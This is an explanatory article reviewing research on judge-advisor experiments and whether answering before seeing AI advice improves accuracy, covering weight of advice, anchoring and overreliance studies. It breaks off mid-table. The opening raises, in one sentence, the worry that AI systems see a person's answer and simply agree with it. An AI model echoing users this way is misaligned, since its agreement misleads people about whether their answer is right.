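# Does judging first change how AI advice influences people?

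## How researchers measure the influence of advice

Judging first means recording one's own answer to a question before seeing an advisor's. For example, a doctor examines a feverish patient, writes "influenza" in her notes, and only then opens an AI system's diagnosis of the same symptoms, which is dengue. She can keep her own answer or take the AI's, but she might have reached a different diagnosis if she had seen the AI's first. Many designers and researchers recommend judging first as a protection against bad AI advice. Critics expect it to make people fail to use good advice because they hold on to what they have written down. Other researchers worry about AI systems that see the person's answer and simply agree with it, and some would keep the two judgments separate and combine them with a formula.

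These claims all concern how far advice shifts people's judgments and whether the shift helps them. Psychologists developed ways to measure both long before people began asking language models for diagnoses.

### The judge-advisor system

The standard experiment on advice is the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate.

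*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a typical experiment. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again, along with their own first answer and an estimate that the computer had drawn at random from fifty given by earlier students. The sample screen, which asks about the opening of the Suez Canal, shows a first estimate of 1905 and an advisor's estimate of 1830. The students then entered a final answer to each question and earned a small bonus for each one that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. They were not told the correct dates during the experiment.

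The usual measure of influence in such an experiment is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give a worked example. A judge says 150, the advisor says 163, and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 units out of a possible 13, so the weight is 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 1 that the judge adopted it, and 0.5 that the judge met the advisor halfway. The same equation, turned round, makes the final estimate a weighted average of the two opinions:

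final estimate = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first estimate

Researchers can't compute the weight of advice without a first estimate. If a judge moves away from the advice, the weight is negative, and researchers typically reset it to zero, which raises averages slightly. This is a minor problem in practice. In Yaniv's first study, over 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice. The measure also can't capture the effect of advice that matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. This gap matters because agreement also influences people. According to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, advice that agrees with a person's first opinion can increase existing overconfidence.

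### How far people move

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, the largest summary of these experiments. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way when it suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The participants' age, their gender and the individualism of their country had no detectable effect. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. The true average may be somewhat lower than 39%, since the team found signs that studies in which people moved less were missing from the published record.

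Whether 39% is too little depends partly on how accurate the judge is compared with the advisor. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight than its relative accuracy justifies. Researchers usually take the term from Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. A low weight doesn't by itself prove discounting, since a specialist who moves a tenth of the way towards a novice's guess may be right to do so.

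Yaniv's students had no such reason to discount advice, because their advisors came from the same population and were about as accurate. The students' first estimates missed by 56 years on average, and the advisors' by 50. Yet the mean weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Since Yaniv knew the true dates, he could work out which weight would have given the most accurate answer to each question. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so for the pair of estimates on the sample screen, a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct date, while the typical 0.27 would have given 1885. The best weight averaged 0.44 over all questions, which is 0.17 above the students' mean, and that gap is a fair measure of how much they discounted. They did not discount blindly, since the more accurate half of the group gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.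 Researchers disagree about why people discount advice at all.

The 48% weight given to advisors with a good reputation is close to the benchmark of one half, but a judge should give more than half the weight to an advisor who really is better.

### Keeping, adopting and compromising

A mean weight of 0.3 can result from ten people each moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from seven keeping their own answers and three adopting the advice outright. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or less, 20% were in the middle, and 22% were 0.7 or more, so the average of 0.27 describes few of the actual decisions.

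Himmelstein and Budescu note that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their dual-hurdle model represents the decision in two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or chooses to compromise, and the model estimates a probability for each. Only a judge who compromises reaches the second stage, deciding how far to move. Each stage has its own predictors, such as the distance between the advice and the first estimate, so researchers can separate what affects whether people use advice from what affects how much of it they use.

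Himmelstein and Budescu also used the two stages to reanalyse older data. In one experiment, people estimated distances between European capitals. Advice close to the judge's own estimate got a low weight because people declined it. The general egocentric discounting in the same data, in which people gave their own estimates too much weight, arose in the second stage, among those who compromised but did not move far enough. In a well-known study, people gave more weight to advice when they believed that it came from an algorithm. The extra weight came from the first stage, where more people adopted the algorithm's number outright, and not from those who compromised. This distinction matters for concerns about uncritical use of AI, because the average weight could be the same whether more people adopt the advice outright or people generally move a little closer to it.

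*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted advice in full fairly rarely. But responses varied widely across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A single study's mean weight therefore does not reliably show what a typical participant did, and participants in two studies with the same mean may have responded to advice very differently.

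### When a low weight is a mistake

How much weight advice deserves is a question with an exact answer, provided that one knows how accurate each party is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive it for the simplest case. Suppose that judge and advisor both miss the true value by random amounts, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. Write J for the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors, A for the spread of the advisor's and w for the weight of advice. The variance of the final estimate, which is the square of its spread, is then

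(1 − w)² × J² + w² × A²

A weight near 0 leaves most of the judge's error in place, and a weight near 1 takes on most of the advisor's. The sum is smallest when

w = J² / (J² + A²)

The best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's error variances, so a less accurate judge should give the advice more weight.

Take a judge whose errors have a spread of 10 and an advisor whose errors have a spread of 5. The best weight is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. Putting other weights into the formula gives the following:

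| Weight of advice | Spread of the final estimate's errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (keep the first estimate) | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 (best) | 4.5 |
| 1 (adopt the advice) | 5.0 |

A judge who gives this advisor a weight of 0.3, which is typical in the experiments, gets only about half of the possible improvement. That weight would be right for a judge with less than half the advisor's error variance, but this judge has four times the advisor's. Adopting the advice outright would be far better, though still slightly worse than the best mixture, because the judge's less accurate estimate contains some information that the advisor's lacks.

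Accuracy also depends on the mix of strategies judges use. If seven judges in ten keep their answer and three adopt the advice, without being able to tell when each is right, the mean weight is again 0.3 but the overall spread of their errors is about 8.8. If all ten move 30% of the way toward the advice instead, the spread falls to 7.2.

When the two parties are equally accurate, a low weight adds much less error. With spreads of 10 on both sides, the best weight of 0.5 leaves a spread of 7.1, and a weight of 0.3 leaves 7.6. This fits Yaniv's finding that advice cut his students' average error from 56 years to 45, even though they discounted it. Raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced their errors by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small to tell from chance. He concluded that most of the gain comes from considering a second opinion at all. That seems right for students advising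 students, but it should not reassure anyone whose advisor is much more accurate than they are.

In practice, the judge doesn't know the two variances, so she has to guess how her accuracy compares with her advisor's, and people guess badly. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting by perceived accuracy tolerates a fair amount of misjudgment. If the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, this weighting still beats a plain average even when she misjudges the difference by half. A plain average is safer when the two are close in ability or the difference is hard to see.

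The condition that the errors are unrelated is harder to relax, because a second opinion is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. If the errors of the judge and advisor in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the judge's own estimate would add nothing.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Much AI advice is a label rather than a number, such as a diagnosis of dengue or influenza, or a recommendation to grant or refuse a loan. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers applied the judge-advisor system to this setting, with the AI as the advisor, in many studies beginning around 2020. A person can't move partway toward a label, so the researchers look at cases where the person and the AI disagree.

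von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used this approach with a task much like the doctor's. Their 46 participants, who were laypeople, decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, then saw an AI's answer and decided again. Four outcomes are of interest:

| First answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
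| Wrong | Right | Switches | Right to switch |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Wrong to stay (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Wrong to switch (overreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Right to stay |

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Researchers calculate two rates from the four counts. The first is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

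Neither rate alone determines how accurate the person's final answers are. Suppose the doctor disagrees with an AI on 50 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 40 of them. She switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 40 and rightly keeps her own on 7 of the other 10. She has overrelied only 3 times and finishes with 31 correct answers. A colleague who always switched would overrely 10 times, the worst possible score, but finish with 40 correct answers. With an AI this accurate, an intervention that halves overreliance can still lower accuracy if it makes people keep more of their own wrong answers.

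Studies also differ in which cases they count. When a person's first answer matches the advice, von Felten and colleagues infer nothing, since the person may have relied on the AI or just kept the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten set such cases aside. Another ten used an older definition based only on the advice and the final answer. Under that definition, a person who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after the AI gives the same one counts as overreliant. The same decisions can therefore yield two different rates of overreliance, so comparisons between studies need some care, especially when one of them never asked for a first answer and could only use the older definition.

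Counting switches also misses cases where advice changes people's confidence but not their answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. After reading the AI's prediction and its explanation, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. The ratings therefore capture the effect on someone who sticks with "yes" but whose confidence falls from 6 to 3.

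### The order of judgments and the meaning of commitment

In the judge-first order, the person records an answer before seeing the advice. In the advice-first order, the person sees the advice before or while forming an answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these orders human-first and AI-first workflows. Other papers call the judge-first order "sequential" or "two-step", and the advice-first order "concurrent" or "one-step".

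The advice-first order is more common in research on AI assistance. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles and counts 131 distinct interaction sequences. In 67 the AI's answer appeared together with the problem, and in 28 the person answered first. For healthcare the counts were 14 and 4. Research on appropriate reliance usually asks for a decision first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so, largely because their measures require it.

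The order in which information appears on a screen does not determine when a person forms a judgment. A doctor who sees the symptoms and the AI's diagnosis on the same page may make up her mind before she reads the diagnosis. When people say that judging first "commits" someone to an answer, they can mean several different things.

The weakest way to judge first is to form an opinion without recording it, as when a doctor thinks "influenza" and writes nothing down. She can also record the opinion privately, in a note or a form that nobody else will read, which gives her a definite answer to compare with the advice. She can go further and tell the patient or a senior colleague, so that other people will notice if she changes her mind. Finally, she can show her answer to the advisor, for instance by typing "I think this is influenza, do you agree?" into a chatbot. Only this last step can change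 the advice itself.

In most judge-advisor experiments, participants only record their estimates privately. Yaniv's students typed theirs into a computer, and in his first study the advisors' estimates had been collected earlier, so no advisor could react to a student's answer. In his second study, the computer instead chose real estimates from such a pool according to their distance from the student's own answer, and the students' average error fell from 50 years to 40. In the third, the computer generated advice by adding between 15 and 75 years to the student's answer or subtracting them from it. Half of these shifts were towards the truth and half were away from it. Students gave this advice weights of between 0.23 and 0.38, similar to those for genuine advice in the first study. Their average error hardly changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4, so the weights alone did not show how little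 the advice helped.

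## The case that judging first protects people from bad advice

A doctor who writes "influenza" before she opens the AI's diagnosis has made a judgment that the AI could not have influenced. She has a record of how she read the symptoms, including anything the AI missed, to compare with its answer. If the AI's diagnosis is dengue, she knows that at least one of them is wrong and that she should look again. If she had read "dengue" first, she might have looked for signs of dengue, found that most of the symptoms fit, and never considered influenza.

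The essay *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* defends this view by distinguishing a double-check from a cross-check. In a double-check, the reader rereads the AI's reasoning. This works when errors are quick to confirm, as with spelling. On a harder question, she can follow every step of a fluent argument, find no contradiction, and still miss that its approach was wrong from the start. In a cross-check, she compares the AI's answer with a view she formed beforehand. A good manager does something similar when she opens a subordinate's report already knowing which results would surprise her. A rough expectation is enough, so she doesn't redo the calculations. On this view, explanations, warnings and careful reading come too late to help much, because the AI's answer has already become the reader's starting point.

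If this is right, people who get the same advice on the same question should end up with more accurate answers when they answer before seeing the advice.

### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared judging before seeing advice ("independent-then-revise") with seeing the advice first ("dependent"). They ran five studies, using advice from people. In their main task, participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph.

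The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one study in which 605 online participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a small bonus for coming within three years. Half received a suggested age before they saw the photograph. The other half guessed from the photograph first, then read the suggestion and could revise their guess. The researchers told both groups that the suggestion was another survey taker's answer. It was the median guess of a separate group, so it was a typical guess for that photograph.

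Fewer of the advice-first participants' guesses ended up close to the advice, even though these participants had no earlier answer to defend. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect, and they found it in all five studies. Advice-first participants were also less confident in the advice. Based on their analysis, the researchers attribute the effect to this lower confidence. In a further study, advice-first participants were more likely to evaluate the advice unfavourably and to search for additional cues.

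Another study, with 1,232 participants, tested accuracy. Some participants received typical advice, and others received extreme advice, which was the highest or lowest estimates from another pool. For a 40-year-old man, the extreme advice might be 20 or 60. Advice-first participants stayed too close to the extreme numbers, which made their guesses worse. They also benefited less than they should have from typical advice, because they moved away from a good number. Judge-first participants were more accurate overall. Extreme advice influenced them less, and they did not move away from typical advice.

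These results support a stronger claim than protection from bad advice, since judging first also brought people closer to good advice. But the advice-first condition was unusual because people saw the advice before the photograph. Someone who reads "41" without a photograph has nothing else to start from. Few real tools give an answer before the user has seen the case, and a doctor has normally met the patient before consulting an AI. The difference between the two orders may well be smaller when people get the evidence and the advice together.

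People also guessed better with advice than without it, whether or not they judged first. If a hospital made its doctors record a diagnosis before opening the AI's, and some of them then stopped opening it, the hospital could lose more accuracy than it gained.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants who judged first followed advice that was close to their own guess and tended to ignore advice that was far from it. This helps when the advice is far from the truth, but it would also keep people from using good advice to correct a bad first guess. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) also studied people with and without prior opinions, but reached the opposite conclusion about which group uses advice better.

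### Why extreme advice pulls and typical advice pushes

Anchoring explains the effect of extreme advice. Suppose the man in the photograph is 40 and the median guess is 41. A participant who reads the advice "60" thinks he looks younger, but lowers her estimate only to 50, which is still too high. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, attribute part of this to a reluctance to make extreme adjustments. In their seven studies, with 5,279 participants, irrelevant cues about what counted as extreme changed how far people adjusted. For example, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the maximum the task allowed.

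Now suppose that the suggestion is 41. The participant starts there and asks whether the man looks older or younger. Almost any adjustment takes her away from a good answer. If she had looked at the photograph first and guessed 42, she would have learned that another person saw nearly the same thing, which is a reason to trust the advice and stay close to it.

On this reading, people make the same mistake in both cases. They start from the advice and adjust by an amount that has little to do with how good it is. In their fifth study, Rader and colleagues found the push-away effect in classic anchoring tasks when the anchor was a median answer, which fits this account. Researchers could easily overlook the effect because some people adjust upwards and others downwards, so the average guess may barely change. To see that too few guesses fall near the anchor, researchers need to know what people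 guess when they haven't seen a number.

A pull towards advice is not always harmful. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins gives the example of a buyer who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. This is sensible as long as the buyer adjusts enough for the extra bedroom.

### The illusion of confirmation

People who see advice first may also lose track of which part of their opinion is their own. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) showed this in three experiments in which University of Waterloo students estimated the dates of 100 historical events.

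In the first experiment, judge-first students estimated the date of an event and then saw another student's estimate. Advice-first students saw the event and the estimate together. This is closer to how many AI tools work than the photograph task was. Everyone then judged how likely it was that the true date fell within an interval around the advisor's estimate, such as 1910 to 1930 for an estimate of 1920. By then both groups had the same information, so they should have been equally confident. But the advice-first students gave an average probability of 53.1%, compared with 48.1% for the judge-first students. The intervals contained the true date 18.5% of the time, so both groups were far too confident, perhaps partly because the response scale started at 50%.

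The third experiment separated deliberate use of the advice from influence that students didn't notice. Its 88 participants gave two dates for each event, first one that was supposed to be their own and then a final answer that could take the advice into account. Judge-first students gave their own date before seeing the advice. Advice-first students had already seen it and were asked for the date they would have given without it.

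| Average result | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of "own" date from the advice | 172 years | 96 years |
| Distance of final date from the advice | 108 years | 73 years |
| Probability given to the interval around the advice | 48.8% | 54.4% |

The advice-first students could not set the advice aside. Their supposedly independent dates were much closer to it than the dates of students who had not yet seen it. This closeness also explained their higher confidence, since seeing the advice first made no further difference once Koehler and Beauregard accounted for the distance between a student's own date and the advice. They call the result an illusion of confirmation. A student sees that the advice agrees with what she takes to be her own opinion and trusts the advice more, although the advice produced part of that agreement.

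Recognizing the advice's influence did not remove the illusion. In the second experiment, some advice-first students rated how much the advice had influenced them, from 0 to 10, before they judged its accuracy. Their most common rating was 10, yet they were as confident in the advice as the advice-first students who gave no rating. This supports the claim that a reminder to think independently comes too late once someone has seen the answer.

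The Waterloo results appear to conflict with the photograph studies, in which participants who saw the advice first had less confidence in it than those who answered first. The kind of advice may explain the difference. Rader and colleagues gave people a median guess, so those who answered first often found that the advice matched their own view. The Waterloo students' advice came from a single student, and those who answered first typically found it about 50 years from their own date. If people judge advice by its distance from their own opinion, answering first should raise their confidence in the first case and lower it in the second. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it.

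Koehler and Beauregard's results don't show that the contamination made the students less accurate. They suggest that it could even help, by offsetting egocentric discounting. By a rough calculation from the table, judge-first students closed 37% of the gap between their first date and the advice, from 172 years to 108. If the advice-first students would also have begun 172 years away, they closed 58% of the gap, most of it before they gave what they thought was their own date. The advisor was a student of median accuracy, so the best weight to give the advice was probably around one half. The judge-first students gave it less than that and the advice-first students gave it more, by similar amounts.

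### Following a wrong answer from an AI

Much of the current concern about bad AI advice comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." The experiments involved 1,372 people and seven reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

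In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These last two figures include problems on which they never opened the chat. Average confidence was also higher among people with access, at 77% against 65.3%, and it did not fall reliably when they received more wrong answers.

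Participants could open the chat at any point, and no condition required them to answer first. Shaw and Nave also did not record what participants thought before consulting the AI. In the second and third experiments, each participant solved one other problem without the chatbot, as a baseline. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they can take an AI's answer without first giving their own, but not whether giving their own first would have helped.

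The 79.8% follow rate also includes people who would have given the intuitive wrong answer without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, they lost a net of roughly 27 correct answers for every 100 times they consulted it when it was wrong. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the follow rate suggests. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it still solved more problems overall (about 51%) than people working alone.

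The third experiment tested a different protection, paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each problem whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong AI answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave therefore recommend feedback and incentives, along with signs of how certain the AI is. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds training and prompts to pause and verify. Neither list includes answering first. The essay on cross-checks uses these experiments to argue for forming an independent view before the AI's answer arrives. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Shaw and Nave did not test it.

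AI advice can also change whether people realise they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, which didn't pay participants for accuracy, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

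These experiments compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, so they don't test the effect of judging first either. They do suggest that answering first could preserve a person's awareness of what she doesn't know. If she has already written "I don't know", she may be less inclined to mistake the AI's confidence for her own knowledge. But she has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's. Forming one takes at least some knowledge of the question, and people often consult an AI because they lack it.

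### When agreement is worth something

Even a person who knows the subject can use an advisor's agreement as a check only if the two reached their answers independently. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%. When they agree, they will therefore be right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time, which is better than either does alone.

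Suppose instead that the doctor reads the AI's answer first and always adopts it. They now agree on every question, but the shared answer is right only 80% of the time. Their agreement gives her no extra evidence that the answer is right, although she may still find it reassuring. If she shows the AI her answer first and the AI always repeats it, they also agree every time but are right only 70% of the time. In practice, the same symptom may mislead both the doctor and the AI even when they judge independently, so the answers they agree on will usually be right somewhat less than 90% of the time.

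People seem to rely on agreement. The thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* discusses earlier experiments in which people may have used agreement as a sign of an advisor's accuracy, although they may also simply prefer advisors who agree with them.

Disagreement is harder to use. In the example with unrelated errors, the doctor and the AI disagree on 38 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of those. By comparing her first answer with the AI's, the doctor can see which cases need another look, but not who is right. If she settled every disagreement in her own favour, she would be right 70% of the time, the same as without the AI. The cross-check helps only if she re-examines the cases where they disagree and is willing to change her mind.

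She also has to keep her first answer from the advisor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* that people who reveal their own view when they ask for advice gain less from averaging the two opinions, because the opinions share sources of error. The same researchers argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that thinking about a question first makes people more likely to reveal their view, because it comes to mind more easily.

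## The case that judging first makes people waste good advice

Suppose the doctor who wrote "influenza" is wrong and the AI's diagnosis of dengue is right. She already has her own opinion and the observations that led her to it, and the AI's answer doesn't fit them. She may examine the patient again, as defenders of judging first hope, or she may decide that the AI has missed something and treat the patient for influenza.

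Critics of judging first argue that it leads people to dismiss good advice, because people who already hold an opinion give less weight to advice that is further from it. If someone's first answer is far from the truth, good advice will be far from her answer, so she will discount it heavily even though she especially needs it. Discounting does more harm when the advice is better, since a more accurate advisor deserves more weight.

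Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this argument directly in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. They recommend suspending judgment, which means considering other people's opinions before forming one's own.

### Weighing advice by its closeness

Yaniv expected people to give less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate. In his example, someone thinks two places are about 10 miles apart. If an advisor says 15, that person can shift their estimate a little, but if the advisor says 80, one of them must be badly wrong, and the person has to decide who.

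Yaniv's second and third studies partly confirm it. In the second, the advice came from real estimates, chosen to be on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's own answer. Yaniv split the students in half by the accuracy of their first answers.

| Weight given to the advice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

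The more knowledgeable half of the students behaved as the critics predict, but the other half did not. Advice reduced the less knowledgeable students' average error by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable ones. Yaniv suggests that when an opinion is far from their own, people who know a subject think the advisor is wrong, while people who know little doubt themselves. If that were always true, the people with the worst first answers would be the least likely to waste advice.

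In the third study, where the computer made up the advice, both the more and the less knowledgeable half of the students gave distant advice less weight. Among the less knowledgeable students, advice that pointed towards the truth got a weight of 0.42 when it was near their first answer and 0.29 when it was far from it. Their first answers missed by 81 years on average, so they had the most to gain from the distant advice, but they moved the smallest share of the way towards it.

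*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate, or far from it, than to advice in between. Ignoring very close advice does little harm, because the two numbers are nearly the same. The critics' argument depends only on the drop in weight at large distances.

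People also favor opinions close to their own when they hear from several advisors at once. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky had 170 students estimate historical dates and then showed them two, four or eight estimates by other students. They compared the students' final answers with those that various simple rules would have produced. With four or eight advisors, the rules that matched best dropped the one or two opinions furthest from the student's own and averaged the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming.

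Rules that drop the opinions furthest from the group's consensus were among the most accurate in the same experiment. The students' mistake was to drop the opinions furthest from their own. They also kept their first answer unchanged in 38 to 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of their first answers were correct. The advice still cut their errors by 27% with two advisors, 28% with four and 33% with eight.

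### Guessing calories without knowing the food

These experiments show that people with opinions underuse advice, but they don't show that having an opinion is the cause. To test that, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compared people who could form an opinion with people who couldn't. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods, but hid the name of the food from half of them. A student who knew the food might read "What is the calorie value of an orange?" A student who didn't would read the same question about "D" and had to rely entirely on estimates by people who had known what D was. Both groups earned a bonus for accurate answers.

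In Study 1, 67 students answered 20 such questions. Those who knew the food recorded an estimate, saw five others that the computer had drawn at random from a pool of 100, and gave a final answer. Blindfolded students saw six estimates from the pool. Both groups therefore had six estimates, but students who knew the food had made one themselves.

Before seeing the advice, students who knew the food missed by 91.2 calories on average, the same as a single estimate from the pool. After seeing it, they missed by 76.2, while the blindfolded students missed by 66.0. A plain average of the six numbers would have reduced the error from 91.2 to about 55. Students who knew the food achieved about 40% of that improvement, and blindfolded students about 70%.

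Students who knew the food kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases, while blindfolded students chose the first number on their list in only 12.3%. The final answers of students who knew the food were on average 27 calories from their own estimate and about 100 from each of the other five. Blindfolded students' final answers were between 84 and 91 calories from every number on the list, so they treated the six nearly alike.

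Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also worked out how much information this wasted. They averaged random sets of estimates from the pool, varying the size of the set. The average of two estimates missed by 74.1 calories, and the average of three by 66.8. Students who knew the food therefore got about as much from six opinions as they would have from averaging two, and blindfolded students got about as much as from averaging three.

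Recording a first answer, which could have made students cling to it, seems to have added little to the effect of knowing the food. In Study 2, none of the 89 students recorded a first estimate. Those who knew the food saw its name together with six estimates and gave a single answer. They missed by 76.0 calories, almost exactly the same as in Study 1.

Study 3 tested a procedure that lets people use their own knowledge after they have used the advice. Half of its 92 students estimated a food's calories from five opinions without knowing what the food was, then learned its name and could revise. They changed their answer about 80% of the time, and their two answers were 56 calories apart on average. Yet learning the name at this later stage hardly changed their accuracy.

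| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of students who knew the food | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Error of blindfolded students | 66.0 | 66.1 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the food |
| Error of a plain average | about 55 | about 54 | about 57 |
| Confidence of students who knew the food | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Confidence of blindfolded students | 47% | 48% | 44%, then 60% after learning the food |

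The students rated their confidence by estimating the chance that their answer was within 15% of the truth. In all three studies, the more accurate group was less confident. The blindfolded students presumably thought that not knowing the food put them at a disadvantage. In Study 3, their confidence rose from 44% to 60% when they learned its name, although their answers got no better. People who choose a procedure by how confident it makes them feel would therefore choose the less accurate one.

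Knowing what the food was should have helped the students somewhat. The sample screen for the orange shows advice of 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50 calories, and anyone who knows the food is an orange has reason to doubt the 320. But the students' knowledge evidently led them to reject useful numbers as well as bad ones.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. As Yaniv and Milyavsky report, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) gave people two advisors' answers to two-option questions. Some people chose an answer before seeing the advice, some saw the question and the advice together, and some saw the advice without the question. Those who answered first were the most accurate, even though they were less likely to change their minds than those who saw both together.

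The form of the advice may explain the conflict. A blindfolded person can estimate the average of six numbers, but given two conflicting answers to a two-option question, she can do little better than guess. Rader and colleagues also found that people did better when they judged first, and their participants got a single suggested age, so they too had nothing to average.

### Standing firm against a majority

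Psychologists once studied resistance to other people's opinions as something to encourage. In their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard tested whether students would yield less to a wrong majority if they first wrote down what they saw.

The experiment adapted a task by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a student picks which of three lines is as long as a given line. The right answer is easy to see, but on 12 of 18 trials the other participants all give the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the others were three accomplices of the experimenters, who spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who pressed buttons to answer and watched lights on a panel that they believed showed the others' answers. Each student did the 18 trials twice, once with the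 lines in view and once from memory, and so could follow the majority into an error up to 24 times.

Deutsch and Gerard varied what the students did before they learned the others' answers. Some wrote nothing. Some wrote each answer on a Magic Pad, a writing pad that goes blank when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased it after the trial, so nobody else would ever know it. Others wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper, which they later threw away. The rest signed their sheets and knew the experimenter would collect them.

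| What students did first | Errors, anonymous | Errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on the pad and erased it | 3.90 | not tested |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

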